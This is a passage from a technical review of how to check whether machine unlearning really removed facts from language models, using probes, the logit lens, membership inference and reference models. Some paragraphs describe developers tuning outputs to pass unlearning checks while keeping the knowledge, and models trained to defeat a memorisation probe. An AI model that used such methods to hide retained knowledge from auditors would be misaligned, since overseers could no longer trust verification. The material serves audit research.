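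Over-suppression is evidence that someone trained the model against the answer, but not that the fact survives. The suppressed references still encode the cities and score far below the never-exposed model. A model that had lost the cities might score just as low, because training that destroyed the fact could also leave a bias against the answer. The size of the drop doesn't show whether the fact survives, since the two NPO models on GPT-2 score between the two suppressed references. Kaleem's comparison has no model that learned the cities and is known to have lost them, so we don't know where such a model would score.

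The test takes little compute if the auditor can read exact probabilities, but with text alone it takes a great many samples. At 1 in 8,100, "Lisbon" should appear about 120 times in a million sampled answers, while the NPO models would almost certainly never produce it. No feasible number of samples could distinguish a log-probability of −33 from one of −46.

### How much of the drop belongs to the forgotten facts

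Part of the drop also occurs for the control people, about whom no model learned anything, so it isn't specific to the forget people. The middle column below measures this part as the average change in the log-probability of the control people's true cities, relative to the never-exposed model. The last column gives the further drop for the forget people.

| Model | Control people (nats) | Further drop for forget people (nats) |
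|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, $k=11$ | −14.1 | −22.7 |
| GPT-2, suppressed, $k=9$ | −10.0 | −8.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO (two seeds) | −15.9 and −16.8 | −7.8 and −9.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed, $k=27$ (two seeds) | −20.6 and −21.4 | −38.8 and −39.4 |
| Qwen3, suppressed, $k=21$ | −13.4 | −44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three seeds) | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 |

General damage accounts for roughly two thirds of the total drop in both NPO models on GPT-2, and for 30 to 43 per cent with NPO on Qwen3. For RMU, the interval around the control change includes zero. The forget-specific drop is distinguishable from zero in every model, though sometimes only narrowly. For the first NPO seed on GPT-2, its 95 per cent interval runs from −13.0 to −2.8.

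The forget people are split evenly among the twelve cities, so NPO lowers the probability of all twelve after prompts of this form. That may be why the true cities of people outside the forget set also became so much less likely. The AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.17 include this general damage because they compare raw log-probabilities. Fine-tuning that inadvertently made every invented person's true city less likely would also lower the AUROC, and only the control people's results would show that the drop had nothing to do with forgetting.

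### The same facts in other words

Kaleem does not state whether he measured these log-probabilities on the training phrasings or on new ones. This matters because unlearning can depend on wording. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes unlearning on six versions of Llama-3.2-3B whose earlier training was done in different orders. The wording used for unlearning became less probable in all six, but paraphrases did so in only two.

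Yang and Yeung looked for the same weakness in nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations of model and seed, or *cells*. Each cell has its own never-exposed reference. They made 820 unlearned candidates from the 45 present models, using several methods and settings. They first judged the candidates in a common way, by how closely their output probabilities matched the reference's on prompts from training. Then they measured the loss on rewordings not used in training or unlearning.

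On those rewordings, the candidates that had passed as adequate had a loss 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, with an interval from 2.48 to 3.16. A lower loss means a higher probability, so these models made the forgotten answers about 17 times more likely than a model that had never learned them would. They had kept knowledge that the training prompts did not bring out. Kaleem cites this gap as the same phenomenon as his own, but his models give the forgotten answers too little probability rather than too much. A single model could do both, over-suppressing an answer in the wording used for unlearning while still showing knowledge of it in other wordings.

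Yang and Yeung's retraining noise for a single fact has a median of 0.93 nats across the five families, so the 2.82-nat gap is about three times the noise or more in at least three of them. In Qwen, the noise is 2.92 nats, so retraining alone could produce a gap of this size on one fact. The average gap is less likely to be due to retraining noise, because noise should raise the loss about as often as it lowers it, and the interval, which allows for variation between cells, is well clear of zero. Yang and Yeung give one figure for all families together, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in Qwen.

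They also built a test for leftover knowledge that needs no never-exposed model. For each fact it takes the change in loss from the original base model,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{candidate}} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{base}},$$

on rewordings, and compares the forget facts with similar invented facts that no model ever learned. If the forget facts have reliably lower values of $\Delta$, the candidate still has an advantage on them.

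With four forget facts and four comparison facts, this test cannot exclude any candidate. The most extreme ranking, with the forget facts in the four lowest places, would occur by chance once in $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ tries, but the correction for testing up to 20 candidates requires odds of 1 in 400. This small version excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 comparison facts, the most extreme ranking has odds of 1 in 4,845, and the test excluded 498. The extra comparison facts required no further training. Yang and Yeung then tried the larger version on models whose knowledge they already knew. It rejected the present model in all 45 cells and accepted the never-exposed model in 44.

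Passing means only that the test detected no leftover knowledge. Of the 322 candidates that passed, 28 per cent were within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level. Yang and Yeung therefore added limits on the distance from the reference and on damage to other knowledge, scaled to each family's retraining noise. Thirty-eight candidates met all the limits, and 29 of them were Qwen models. When the limits for every family were scaled to the smallest family's noise, four candidates remained. Families with noisier retraining get wider limits, so their models pass more easily without having forgotten any better.

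### What a tester can settle without a reference

Yang and Yeung's theorem concerns a tester who must choose an adequate model from a set of candidates without a never-exposed model for reference. A candidate is adequate if its loss on the forget facts is at least $\tau^*$, the never-exposed model's loss on those facts, and it is close to the never-exposed model overall. The tester doesn't know $\tau^*$ but observes evidence $X$: each candidate's loss on the forget facts, the present model's losses on facts that no model learned, and a score for how closely each candidate returns to the present model after relearning the forget facts.

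If $X$ determines $\tau^*$, the tester can discard every candidate whose loss is too low and choose the remaining candidate with the best return score. This works assuming that candidate is close to the never-exposed model. If $X$ does not determine $\tau^*$, two situations have the same evidence but different correct levels, so the tester will make the same choice in both. Yang and Yeung assume that no candidate is adequate in both situations, so the choice must be wrong in at least one.

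The impossibility result depends heavily on that second assumption. If the two correct levels were a tenth of a nat apart, one candidate could easily satisfy both, and the result would no longer hold. The result is strongest when the levels are far apart, as they can be when the retained data might reveal a fact. A third assumption, that losses on never-learned facts can stand in for losses on forgotten ones, gives a practical way to find $\tau^*$. It is reasonable for arbitrary invented facts but not for TOFU's. None of this rules out certification by someone who can inspect the weights or who knows how the developer trained the model.

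*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that output checks also assume an output resembling unlearning reflects a change in the model, but a developer can adjust outputs to pass these checks while leaving the knowledge in place.

A model's outputs can refute a claim of removal more easily than they can confirm it. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test a formal guarantee that no outcome is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the unlearned model as with a retrained one, or the reverse. Their auditor includes random batches of data in training, unlearns them, and guesses from the resulting model which batches had been used. If it guesses better than chance, it can calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

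One method's proof of removal depends on convexity, a mathematical condition that the network did not meet. It got a bound of 142.5 on an image classifier, which refutes any useful guarantee. Low bounds are harder to interpret, because the model may have forgotten the data or the auditor may have been too weak to detect what remained. One certified method got a bound of about zero even when its guarantee was as loose as $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$. Gradient ascent followed by ordinary fine-tuning got 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text and about 80 on the image classifier. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did not test large language models.

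### Measuring what chance is

Evaluators often check deletion with *membership inference*, which uses a model's loss to predict whether a record was in its training data. They compare the deleted records with records the model never saw, and usually take an AUROC near 0.5 to mean that the model has forgotten. *Position*, a 2026 paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that a claim of unlearning needs an explicit reference model trained without the data. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show how the usual interpretation of AUROC goes wrong without such a model.

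They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 200 records chosen for deletion. The retrained models never saw those 200 during fine-tuning, so a sound test should score them near 0.5. The test scored both at 0.47 with scientific abstracts from the ArxivMIA dataset, but it scored Llama at 0.12 and Qwen at 0.26 with book passages from the BookMIA dataset. Anyone using the BookMIA version would have concluded that exact retraining had failed to delete the records.

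The comparison was flawed because the deleted records came from one pool of books and the "unseen" records from another. Fine-tuning on the remaining 800 records from the first pool apparently helped the model with other records from that pool. When Gulati and Wunder took unseen records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the Qwen score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this check after seeing the problem, and only on Qwen. Testing the base model beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because it scored about 0.46 on both datasets.

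Their audit therefore begins with a gate. The evaluator may use a membership test only if exact retraining scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. The next step is to find out how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. For a set of records $P$ and mean loss $L$, they define the shift as

$$\mathrm{shift}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(F) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(F)},$$

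where $F$ is the set of deleted records. On $F$, a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the same change as exact retraining.

A *null refit*, which repeats the original fine-tuning with a new random seed, produced shifts of 0.001 on ArxivMIA and −0.008 on BookMIA. A *routine update*, which trains the model on 200 fresh records and deletes nothing, produced shifts of 0.132 and 0.063. A routine update can therefore look like a small amount of forgetting. Fine-tuning Kaleem's present model on unrelated facts could provide the same control. It would show how far the log-probabilities of the true cities fall without any unlearning.

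A candidate must then meet all of these conditions at the same checkpoint. Its membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its shift must be at least 0.5 on the deleted records and at most 0.2 in either direction on the retained ones. Perplexity may rise by no more than 10 per cent on retained or held-out text, and training must not have broken down numerically. Exact retraining met all the conditions on ArxivMIA with Llama, for each of three seeds. No tested setting of gradient difference, NPO or SCRUB did so. SCRUB trains a student to copy the original model on retained records and diverge from it on deleted ones.

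The joint conditions matter because wrecking a model also brings its membership score to chance. Four of seven gradient-difference settings on ArxivMIA had average scores inside the accepted range, but their perplexity on retained text had risen at least 12-fold, and as much as 49 million-fold. Averages over seeds can also hide failures. One setting met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only one of its three checkpoints met both, and none passed the membership test. The limits are engineering choices, and three seeds on two small models don't show that these methods always fail.

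Gulati and Wunder also tested whether someone with both the original model and the model after deletion could identify the deleted records. The change in loss alone was enough to do this almost perfectly for exactly retrained models, with AUROCs above 0.99. The retrained models had never seen the deleted records in fine-tuning, so an observer can detect a deletion even when it is complete.

### Recognising an unlearned model by its prose

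An observer may be able to detect unlearning from written answers alone, without probabilities. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, unlearned hazardous knowledge from four chat models and trained a classifier to tell each unlearned model's answers from the original's. They trained it on an equal mix of answers to WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions and MMLU's general ones, then tested it on unseen prompts, including everyday requests from the UltraChat dataset. The figures are percentages of answers the classifier labelled correctly, and guessing would give 50.

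| Method and model | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| RMU, Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| NPO, Zephyr-7B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| NPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| NPO, Qwen2.5-14B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| NPO, Yi-34B | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

The classifier detects RMU mainly from answers on the subject RMU targeted, where the models often produce garbled text. On unrelated prompts, it does no better than guessing for Zephyr but very well for Yi-34B. When it was trained only on answers to WMDP questions, its accuracy on MMLU answers fell to between 52 and 61 per cent for all four models. NPO is recognisable on both targeted and unrelated prompts. Even a classifier trained only on MMLU answers identified the source of more than 99 per cent of answers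 to WMDP questions.

The classifiers probably recognise NPO-trained models largely by the damage NPO does to them. It lowered Yi-34B's MMLU accuracy from 72 to 42 per cent, and the model's written answers to MMLU questions had almost no words in common with the original's. Qwen2.5-14B lost only about five points and was just as easy to recognise, but a model can still choose the right option when its writing has badly degraded. *Seamless Deception* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that Chen and colleagues did not test whether their classifiers work on topics or model architectures absent from their training data.

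These results are also limited because the classifiers separate an unlearned model from the original, which still has the knowledge. A never-exposed model would also answer hazardous questions differently from the original, so a classifier might well learn to recognise it too. It might also recognise an original model after a routine update. High accuracy therefore shows that the two models' outputs differ, and on unrelated prompts it suggests that the intervention had wide side effects. To show that the traces come from unlearning, the classifier would have to separate unlearned models from never-exposed and routinely updated ones.

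## Reading a fact from hidden states

A model may still link Ilka Moravent to Lisbon even if it assigns "Lisbon" a very low probability. We can look for that link in the residual stream with linear probes and the logit lens. Each method predicts the city from a hidden state, and we can compare that prediction with the one from a model that was never exposed to the fact.

### Training a linear probe

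Kaleem's probe is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. He trains and tests it as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Ilka Moravent was born in the city of" and record the hidden state at the last token, after a chosen layer. In GPT-2 Small this vector $h$ contains 768 numbers.
2. Label the vector with the person's true city, whatever the model itself would answer.
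3. Do the same for the other people, then divide them into four groups, keeping all the prompts about one person together.
4. Train the probe on three groups and score the people in the fourth. Rotate the groups until everyone has a score, and run the whole procedure three times.

The probe gives each city $c$ the probability

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'})}$$

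where the probe learns a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$ for each city. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The result would mean little if the probe were tested on people it had trained on. The forget set has 288 prompts, and the probe has 768 weights for each city. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any set of labels, even random ones. A probe tested on its training prompts could therefore predict Lisbon for Ilka Moravent from the hidden states of a never-exposed model, because it had learned to associate her name with Lisbon from the training labels. Testing it on new phrasings wouldn't help, because they contain her name too.

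Leaving her out of the probe's training data removes this shortcut. The probe then has to learn the hidden-state pattern for "Lisbon" from other people born there and detect it when the prompt is about her.

### When a probe succeeds without the fact

A probe can beat chance for reasons unrelated to memory, even on people who were not in its training data. A common control task is to shuffle the cities among the people and retrain the probe. The new score shows how well the method does when the cities have no real link to the people, and it can be well above zero in a small sample.

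Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe uses facts the model memorised or clues in the names. If everyone born in Lisbon had a Portuguese name, a probe could predict the city from the names on any model, and shuffling would remove its advantage just as it would if the model had memorised the facts. The never-exposed model is the better control here because it keeps the names, prompts and true labels and removes only the training on the facts. On that model, Kaleem's probe predicts the right city for 10 per cent of the forget people, about what guessing would give.

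A probe can also learn the task from its own training data. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, leaving out one of its ten classes. They then trained a linear probe on the network's features, using labelled images from all ten classes. The probe recognised 77 per cent of test images from the missing class. The features the network had learned for the other nine classes were good enough for the probe to learn the tenth from the labelled images.

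Holding out images does not prevent this, because a new photograph of an aeroplane looks like other photographs of aeroplanes. Ilka Moravent's birth city, however, cannot be inferred from facts about the other people. Comparison with a never-exposed model is therefore even more necessary for probe results on broad categories than for results on arbitrary facts.

The choice of label also matters, because a probe trained to predict whether a prompt concerns the forget set may succeed by detecting the topic, the writing style or how familiar a name is. Its success would then not show whether the model holds the answers. Kaleem's probe chooses among twelve cities, and people from every city appear in the same sentence templates, so neither the topic nor the wording helps.

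### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state after layer $\ell$, skips the layers above, and applies the model's final normalisation (LN) and output matrix $W_U$ straight away:

$$\log p^{\ell}(c) = \log\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\right)_c$$

The lens's output after the top layer is the model's actual output. After an earlier layer, it is the answer the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. Kaleem scores the lens's answers for his twelve cities on both models.

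A smaller example has only three cities. After layer 8, the lens gives Lisbon a logit of 4 and Paris and Oslo 1 each, so Lisbon has a probability of 0.91, or a log-probability of −0.1 nats. If the layers above then subtract 8 from Lisbon's logit and don't change the others, its probability falls to 0.003, or −5.7 nats. The answer was readable at layer 8, and the layers above removed it. Kaleem records each person's highest reading over the middle layers (the *lens peak*) and the fall from that peak to the output (the *lens drop*), which here is 5.6 nats.

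The lens has no fitted parameters, so it can't learn anyone's city from labels. But it works at a middle layer only if that layer represents "Lisbon" in the same direction that the output matrix uses. If layer 5 uses some other direction and layer 9 converts it, the lens misses the city at layer 5, while a probe might detect it easily. A high lens reading is therefore stronger evidence that the city is represented than a low reading is that it isn't. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for this mismatch, but Kaleem avoids it so that no fitted component can absorb the effect he wants to measure.

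### Readings on models of known state

The internal readings clearly separate the suppressed references from a never-exposed model, while accuracy barely does. The table gives AUROCs for the 48 forget people against the first never-exposed model.

| Reading | GPT-2, $k=11$ | GPT-2, $k=9$ | Qwen3, suppressed references | Other never-exposed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe after layer 9 | 0.91 | 0.88 | not applicable | 0.44 to 0.56 |
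| Probe after the last layer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Lens peak, middle layers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Lens drop to the output | not given | not given | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.37 to 0.63 (Qwen3) |

The lens does better than the probe on GPT-2, perhaps because of sample size. The lens uses the output matrix, which the model learned over its whole training, while the probe has to learn twelve directions from a small group of people. A weak probe score may mean only that the probe had too few examples.

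A probe can work on the hidden state after the last layer even though, in the $k=11$ reference, the model's own output matrix turns that state into a probability of about one in 10²⁰ for the true city. The probe's weights can have any sign, so it can treat a low score for a city as evidence for that city. If unlearning pushes each person's hidden state away from their own city, an unusually low score for Lisbon suggests that Lisbon is the answer, and the probe can learn this rule from other people. Kaleem doesn't report what cue his probes use. If they use this one, they are detecting the suppression rather than the original representation of the fact, although the model could hardly suppress Lisbon specifically for Ilka Moravent without some link between them.

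The lens also shows where the answer disappears. The readings for the suppressed references necessarily match the present model's up to the frozen boundary, and fall only in the trained layers above it. An auditor who found readings in an unfamiliar model that were high in the middle layers and low at the output would have good reason to suspect late suppression.

But these references are easy cases because their lower layers are unchanged. Kaleem's probes scored close to the never-exposed level on his NPO and RMU models, but that alone doesn't show that the cities are gone from the models. The probe reads only one token position, and Nief and colleagues found that models sometimes encode a fact at the name itself, several tokens earlier. The probe also misses anything stored in a non-linear form, and anything in the weights that the prompt doesn't bring into the residual stream.

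### Why distance moved is not information lost

A simpler idea is to measure how far unlearning has moved the hidden states. The earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study used a rule of this kind, which he now tests on cases with known answers. Write $h_M$ for a hidden state in the model under test and $h_P$ for the same state in the present reference. The *drift ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } \|h_M - h_P\| / \|h_P\| \text{ over forget people}}{\text{average of } \|h_M - h_P\| / \|h_P\| \text{ over control people}}$$

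and the rule counts a change as specific to the forget set if $R$ is at least 1.5.

One of the known cases uses LEACE, a procedure for erasing a concept from a set of vectors. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary with a label, here the city, and removes the vectors' components along those directions. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the label from the vectors better than a classifier that ignores them.

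| Case | Known state | Drift ratio | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, GPT-2 | No linear information about the city | 1.08 to 1.40 | Rejected at every layer |
| LEACE, Qwen3 | No linear information about the city | 1.45 at layers 14 and 19; 1.56 to 1.83 from layer 21 up | Rejected at layers 14 and 19, accepted from 21 up |
| Never-exposed, GPT-2 | Never learned the cities | 1.02 to 1.26 | Rejected at every layer |
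| Suppressed, $k=27$, Qwen3 | Lower 27 layers unchanged | 1.60 at the last layer | Accepted |

An eraser passes the rule if its untouched layers still hold the cities. It fails if it has removed the information, and so does a model that never had it.

A two-dimensional example shows why the distance a hidden state moves doesn't measure how much information it loses. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for people born in Lisbon and −1 for people born in Oslo, and the second is unrelated to cities. Adding 10 to everyone's second coordinate moves each vector a distance of 10, but the city can still be read from the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero erases the distinction between the cities, though it moves each vector a distance of only 1. A real hidden state has hundreds of coordinates, most of which encode grammar, position and other things, so the part that encodes the city can be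 a small share of the vector's length.

Dividing by the control people's drift does not solve this. The model is about to name a city for the control people too, so an eraser that removes the "city" directions shifts both groups' hidden states, and the ratio stays near 1.

After the LEACE erasure, Kaleem's probe has an accuracy of 0.0 at every layer, which is strangely low because a probe with no information should still be right about one time in twelve. This is probably because the eraser and the probe share their data. LEACE makes the average hidden state of the Lisbon people equal to everyone else's average. Suppose there are three Lisbon people and, along some direction, their offsets from the overall average are +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. If we hold out the first, the other two average −1, so the probe learns that Lisbon is on the negative side and gets the first person wrong.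 If we hold out either of the others, the remaining two average +0.5, and the probe gets that person wrong as well.

A score far below chance can therefore arise arithmetically from forcing a small group's average to a fixed value. This doesn't undermine Kaleem's objection to the drift rule, which requires only that no linear classifier works for the whole set. But LEACE is a known case of removal only in that sense. It edits hidden states without changing the weights, and it may leave non-linear traces.

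### Classifiers that no longer match their features

Gao and colleagues examined the internals of unlearned image classifiers to see what unlearning had changed. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector $w_k$ per class and chooses the class whose vector best matches the image's features. In a thoroughly trained network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ points in nearly the same direction as $\mu_k$. This pattern is called *neural collapse*.

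After unlearning, the features of the forgotten class often still form a cluster, but the weight vector for that class no longer points at it. Gao and colleagues name this *feature-classifier misalignment*. Assuming neural collapse and fixed features, they prove that a form of gradient ascent with a retain term ends with

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

so the vector points directly away from the class it used to detect. The network then ranks the right class last when it compares directions, much as an over-suppressed language model ranks Lisbon below every other city.

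An experiment on CIFAR-10 confirmed that changing the last layer is enough to make a model fail on a class. Training only that layer, with random labels for the forgotten class, cut accuracy on that class from 94 per cent to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes at 93 per cent. The features below the last layer did not change.

Their title calls unlearning an illusion, and their main evidence is how well probes recover the forgotten classes. Results from the never-exposed networks make that evidence more mixed. The table shows the percentage of forgotten-class images that a probe recognised. Every unlearned network's own accuracy on those classes was below 1 per cent.

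| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Never-exposed | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

When one CIFAR-10 class is removed with random labels or SalUn, a probe's accuracy on that class is about 15 points higher than in a network never exposed to it, which is good evidence that some knowledge remains. With SCRUB and gradient ascent, accuracy is below this never-exposed baseline. When one CIFAR-100 class is removed, all four methods are below the baseline, so the probe gives no evidence of retained knowledge, even though it recovers accuracy close to the original network's. When ten classes are removed, all four are above the baseline, though gradient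 ascent only slightly.

Another of their measures, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, separates the CIFAR-10 cases better. It gets 80 per cent of the forgotten class right after random-label unlearning, compared with 47 per cent in the never-exposed network.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the never-exposed network has transferable features, but they take this as a reason to make the forgotten class even less readable than it is in that network. They propose tying each weight vector to its class average, so that unlearning has to change the features to change the answer. With this change, one method leaves the forgotten CIFAR-10 class only 31 per cent readable. That may help someone who wants the class to be hard to relearn, but it goes well past imitating a network that never saw the class. With random labels, the same change mostly prevented forgetting,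 and the network still correctly classified 81 per cent of the images it was meant to forget.

### A signature of memorised text

Kaleem's probe is used to find which city a hidden state encodes. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, test more generally whether hidden states show that a model has memorised the passage it is reading. They use passages that language models can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. For each passage, they write a paraphrase in a similar style, which the model can't recite. They train a linear probe to separate memorised passages from paraphrases and test it on a pair it has never seen.

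To allow for differences that have nothing to do with memory, they train a second probe to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The *memorisation-specific gap* at layer depth $d$ is the difference between the two held-out accuracies:

$$g_d = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{memorised vs paraphrase}}(d) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}}(d).$$

This control matters because even the two sets of paraphrases can be separated with about 80 per cent accuracy in the middle of Mistral-7B. The average gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

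Part of the gap comes from the texts rather than from memory. In a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, the average gap was 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same passages. One likely reason is that the paraphrases are odd texts. "Permission is hereby granted" becomes "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", and the second paraphrase also withholds permission. Comparing two odd refusals doesn't control for the difference between an odd text and an ordinary one. The profile across layers is better evidence of memory, because the gap in the random network disappears by the last layer, while in the trained model it peaks at 0.64 at the fourth of six layers.

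Rupa and Andy ran a larger test without invented paraphrases. They compared 30 passages that Pythia-70M reproduces almost perfectly from its training corpus with passages from the same parts of the corpus that it reproduces poorly. The gap between the two groups reached 0.41. Twenty-eight of the 30 memorised passages come from GitHub, so the result is evidence of the signature in code and licences more than in prose.

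When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe reads from the hidden states at the fourth layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited the memorised text, which lost at most 0.12 nats per token. A probe can therefore detect information that the model barely uses to produce its answer.

Rupa and Andy then tested whether unlearning removes the signature. They trained a tiny transformer to recite one secret sentence and applied five published unlearning methods. Four stopped the recitation, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 after all five. They repeated the experiment with their own editing method on eight other models, each with a different secret, and the probe again scored 1.000 every time, whether or not the secret had been suppressed. These are their most striking figures but also the least informative, because each model had memorised only one secret,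 which left no second one on which to test the probe. They themselves call these scores "saturated by construction".

A version with nine secrets allows a proper test. A student that had memorised the secrets was trained to copy a teacher that had seen the same openings with constantly changing endings, and so had nothing fixed to memorise. The student's probability of completing a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, but the probe's best accuracy was 0.92 on the student and 0.66 on the teacher. This agrees with the relearning result of Lee and colleagues, whose student also copied a never-exposed model without acquiring its internal state. However, the comparison uses only one teacher, so we don't know how much the probe's accuracy varies between models that never memorised the secrets.

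On Pythia-70M, gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning left the probe's accuracy at 0.929, the same as before unlearning, while RMU lowered it to 0.857. These values match 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, as we would expect from seven memorised passages and seven paraphrases. The gap between RMU and the other methods would then be a single answer, which is very little evidence of a real difference.

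Rupa and Andy also trained models to defeat the probe, by shrinking the difference between memorised text and paraphrase along the direction the probe uses. The probe's accuracy at the last layer of Pythia-70M fell to 0.000. They point out that an auditor might mistake this for perfect erasure, even though reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. They recommend reporting $\max(\text{acc}, 1-\text{acc})$ instead of accuracy alone.

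The warning is sound, but less may survive than the corrected figure of 1.000 suggests. Training that drives the average difference towards zero can produce the same reversal as LEACE. In that case, reversing the probe would work on the passages used in the training and perhaps on no others. Testing the reversed probe on memorised passages left out of the training would settle this. There is firmer evidence that something remained. The training had acted only on the last token, and a new probe that averaged the hidden states over all token positions had a corrected accuracy of 0.91 to 0.96 in the middle layers.

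The signature doesn't carry over to facts like Ilka Moravent's. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned a secret into Pythia-70M and applied the probe they had trained on naturally memorised passages. Its accuracy was 0.50 at every depth but one, where it was 0.52. Training a probe on five such secrets didn't help. Brief fine-tuning and long exposure in pretraining seem to leave different traces, at least at this model size, so we should be careful about applying results from planted facts to pretrained ones, or the reverse.

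### Activation fragmentation

The name-replacement test of Peleg and colleagues needs neither a trained probe nor a never-exposed model. "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden", for example, and "Hogwarts" becomes "Crystal Academy". For question $q_i$ and its altered version $a_i$, the difference vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta v_i = h^{\ell}(q_i) - h^{\ell}(a_i),$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the average hidden state over all tokens. Subtracting should cancel the grammar that the two versions share. Peleg and colleagues expect the vectors to scatter, or *fragment*, if the model doesn't know the subject.

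To measure the scatter, they stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute an entropy:

$$K = \frac{ZZ^{\top}}{\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^{\top})}, \qquad S_2 = -\log_2 \mathrm{tr}(K^2).$$

$S_2$ is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and $\log_2 96$, or about 6.6, if 96 vectors of equal length are all at right angles to one another. We can read $2^{S_2}$ as the effective number of directions in use. For Llama-3-8B, $S_2$ was 3.76 on the Harry Potter questions and 4.58 on the invented authors from TOFU, which correspond to about 14 and 24 directions. $S_2$ was lower on the Harry Potter questions in all ten models. Other versions of the measure average the vectors in ten random batches and compare the directions of the averages.

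Fame or Harry Potter's recurring cast could produce this alignment. The two sets of questions also differ in origin, since one comes from a question set on the novels and GPT-4 wrote the other about authors' lives and works. Even with no names replaced, the entropy of the raw hidden states separated the two sets in every model. We would expect this if the questions differed in style or variety, although knowledge could contribute too.

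The models answered only 4 to 32 per cent of the Harry Potter questions correctly, so on this evidence the "known" group consists mostly of facts they couldn't supply. The alignment of the difference vectors didn't rise with accuracy either. Gemma-2B answered the fewest questions correctly and had the most closely aligned vectors, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that the batch averages all point the same way. Qwen2.5-14B answered the most correctly and scored 0.70, almost the same as its 0.69 on the invented authors. These scores may not be comparable across architectures. A better test would be to check, within each model, whether the difference vectors for Harry Potter questions it can answer separate from those for questions it can't.

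The input texts contain both the questions and the answers. The measure therefore reflects how a model processes a statement it is given, rather than how it recalls a missing answer.

The choice of layer inflates the results further. For each version of the measure, Peleg and colleagues report the separation between Harry Potter and TOFU at the layer where it is greatest. The highest of 30 or so noisy values will be high even if the typical value is not. For one of their batch measures, the separation at the chosen layers was 21.5 standard deviations. At a fixed depth of 80 per cent it was 1.65, and in a check on batch size, with the same ten batches, it was 0.49 and could easily have been chance. The fixed-depth result suggests that the two sets of questions differ in most models, and it held when they chose the depth using the other models. But choosing the layer more carefully doesn't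 remove the differences between the questions.

Kaleem's lens peak also takes the best score from several layers, but he does the same for the never-exposed model, so the selection raises both scores. Peleg and colleagues choose the layer using the same difference they then report.

They also tested whether fragmentation predicts how easily someone can recover knowledge of a subject after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge. The results are rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

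| Attempt at recovery | Measure of scatter | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Five example questions and answers in the prompt | Distance between batch averages | −0.51 |
| A string of tokens chosen by an algorithm to force the answer | Entropy of the raw hidden states | +0.45 |
| Adding a difference vector to the hidden state | Entropy of the difference vectors | +0.48 |

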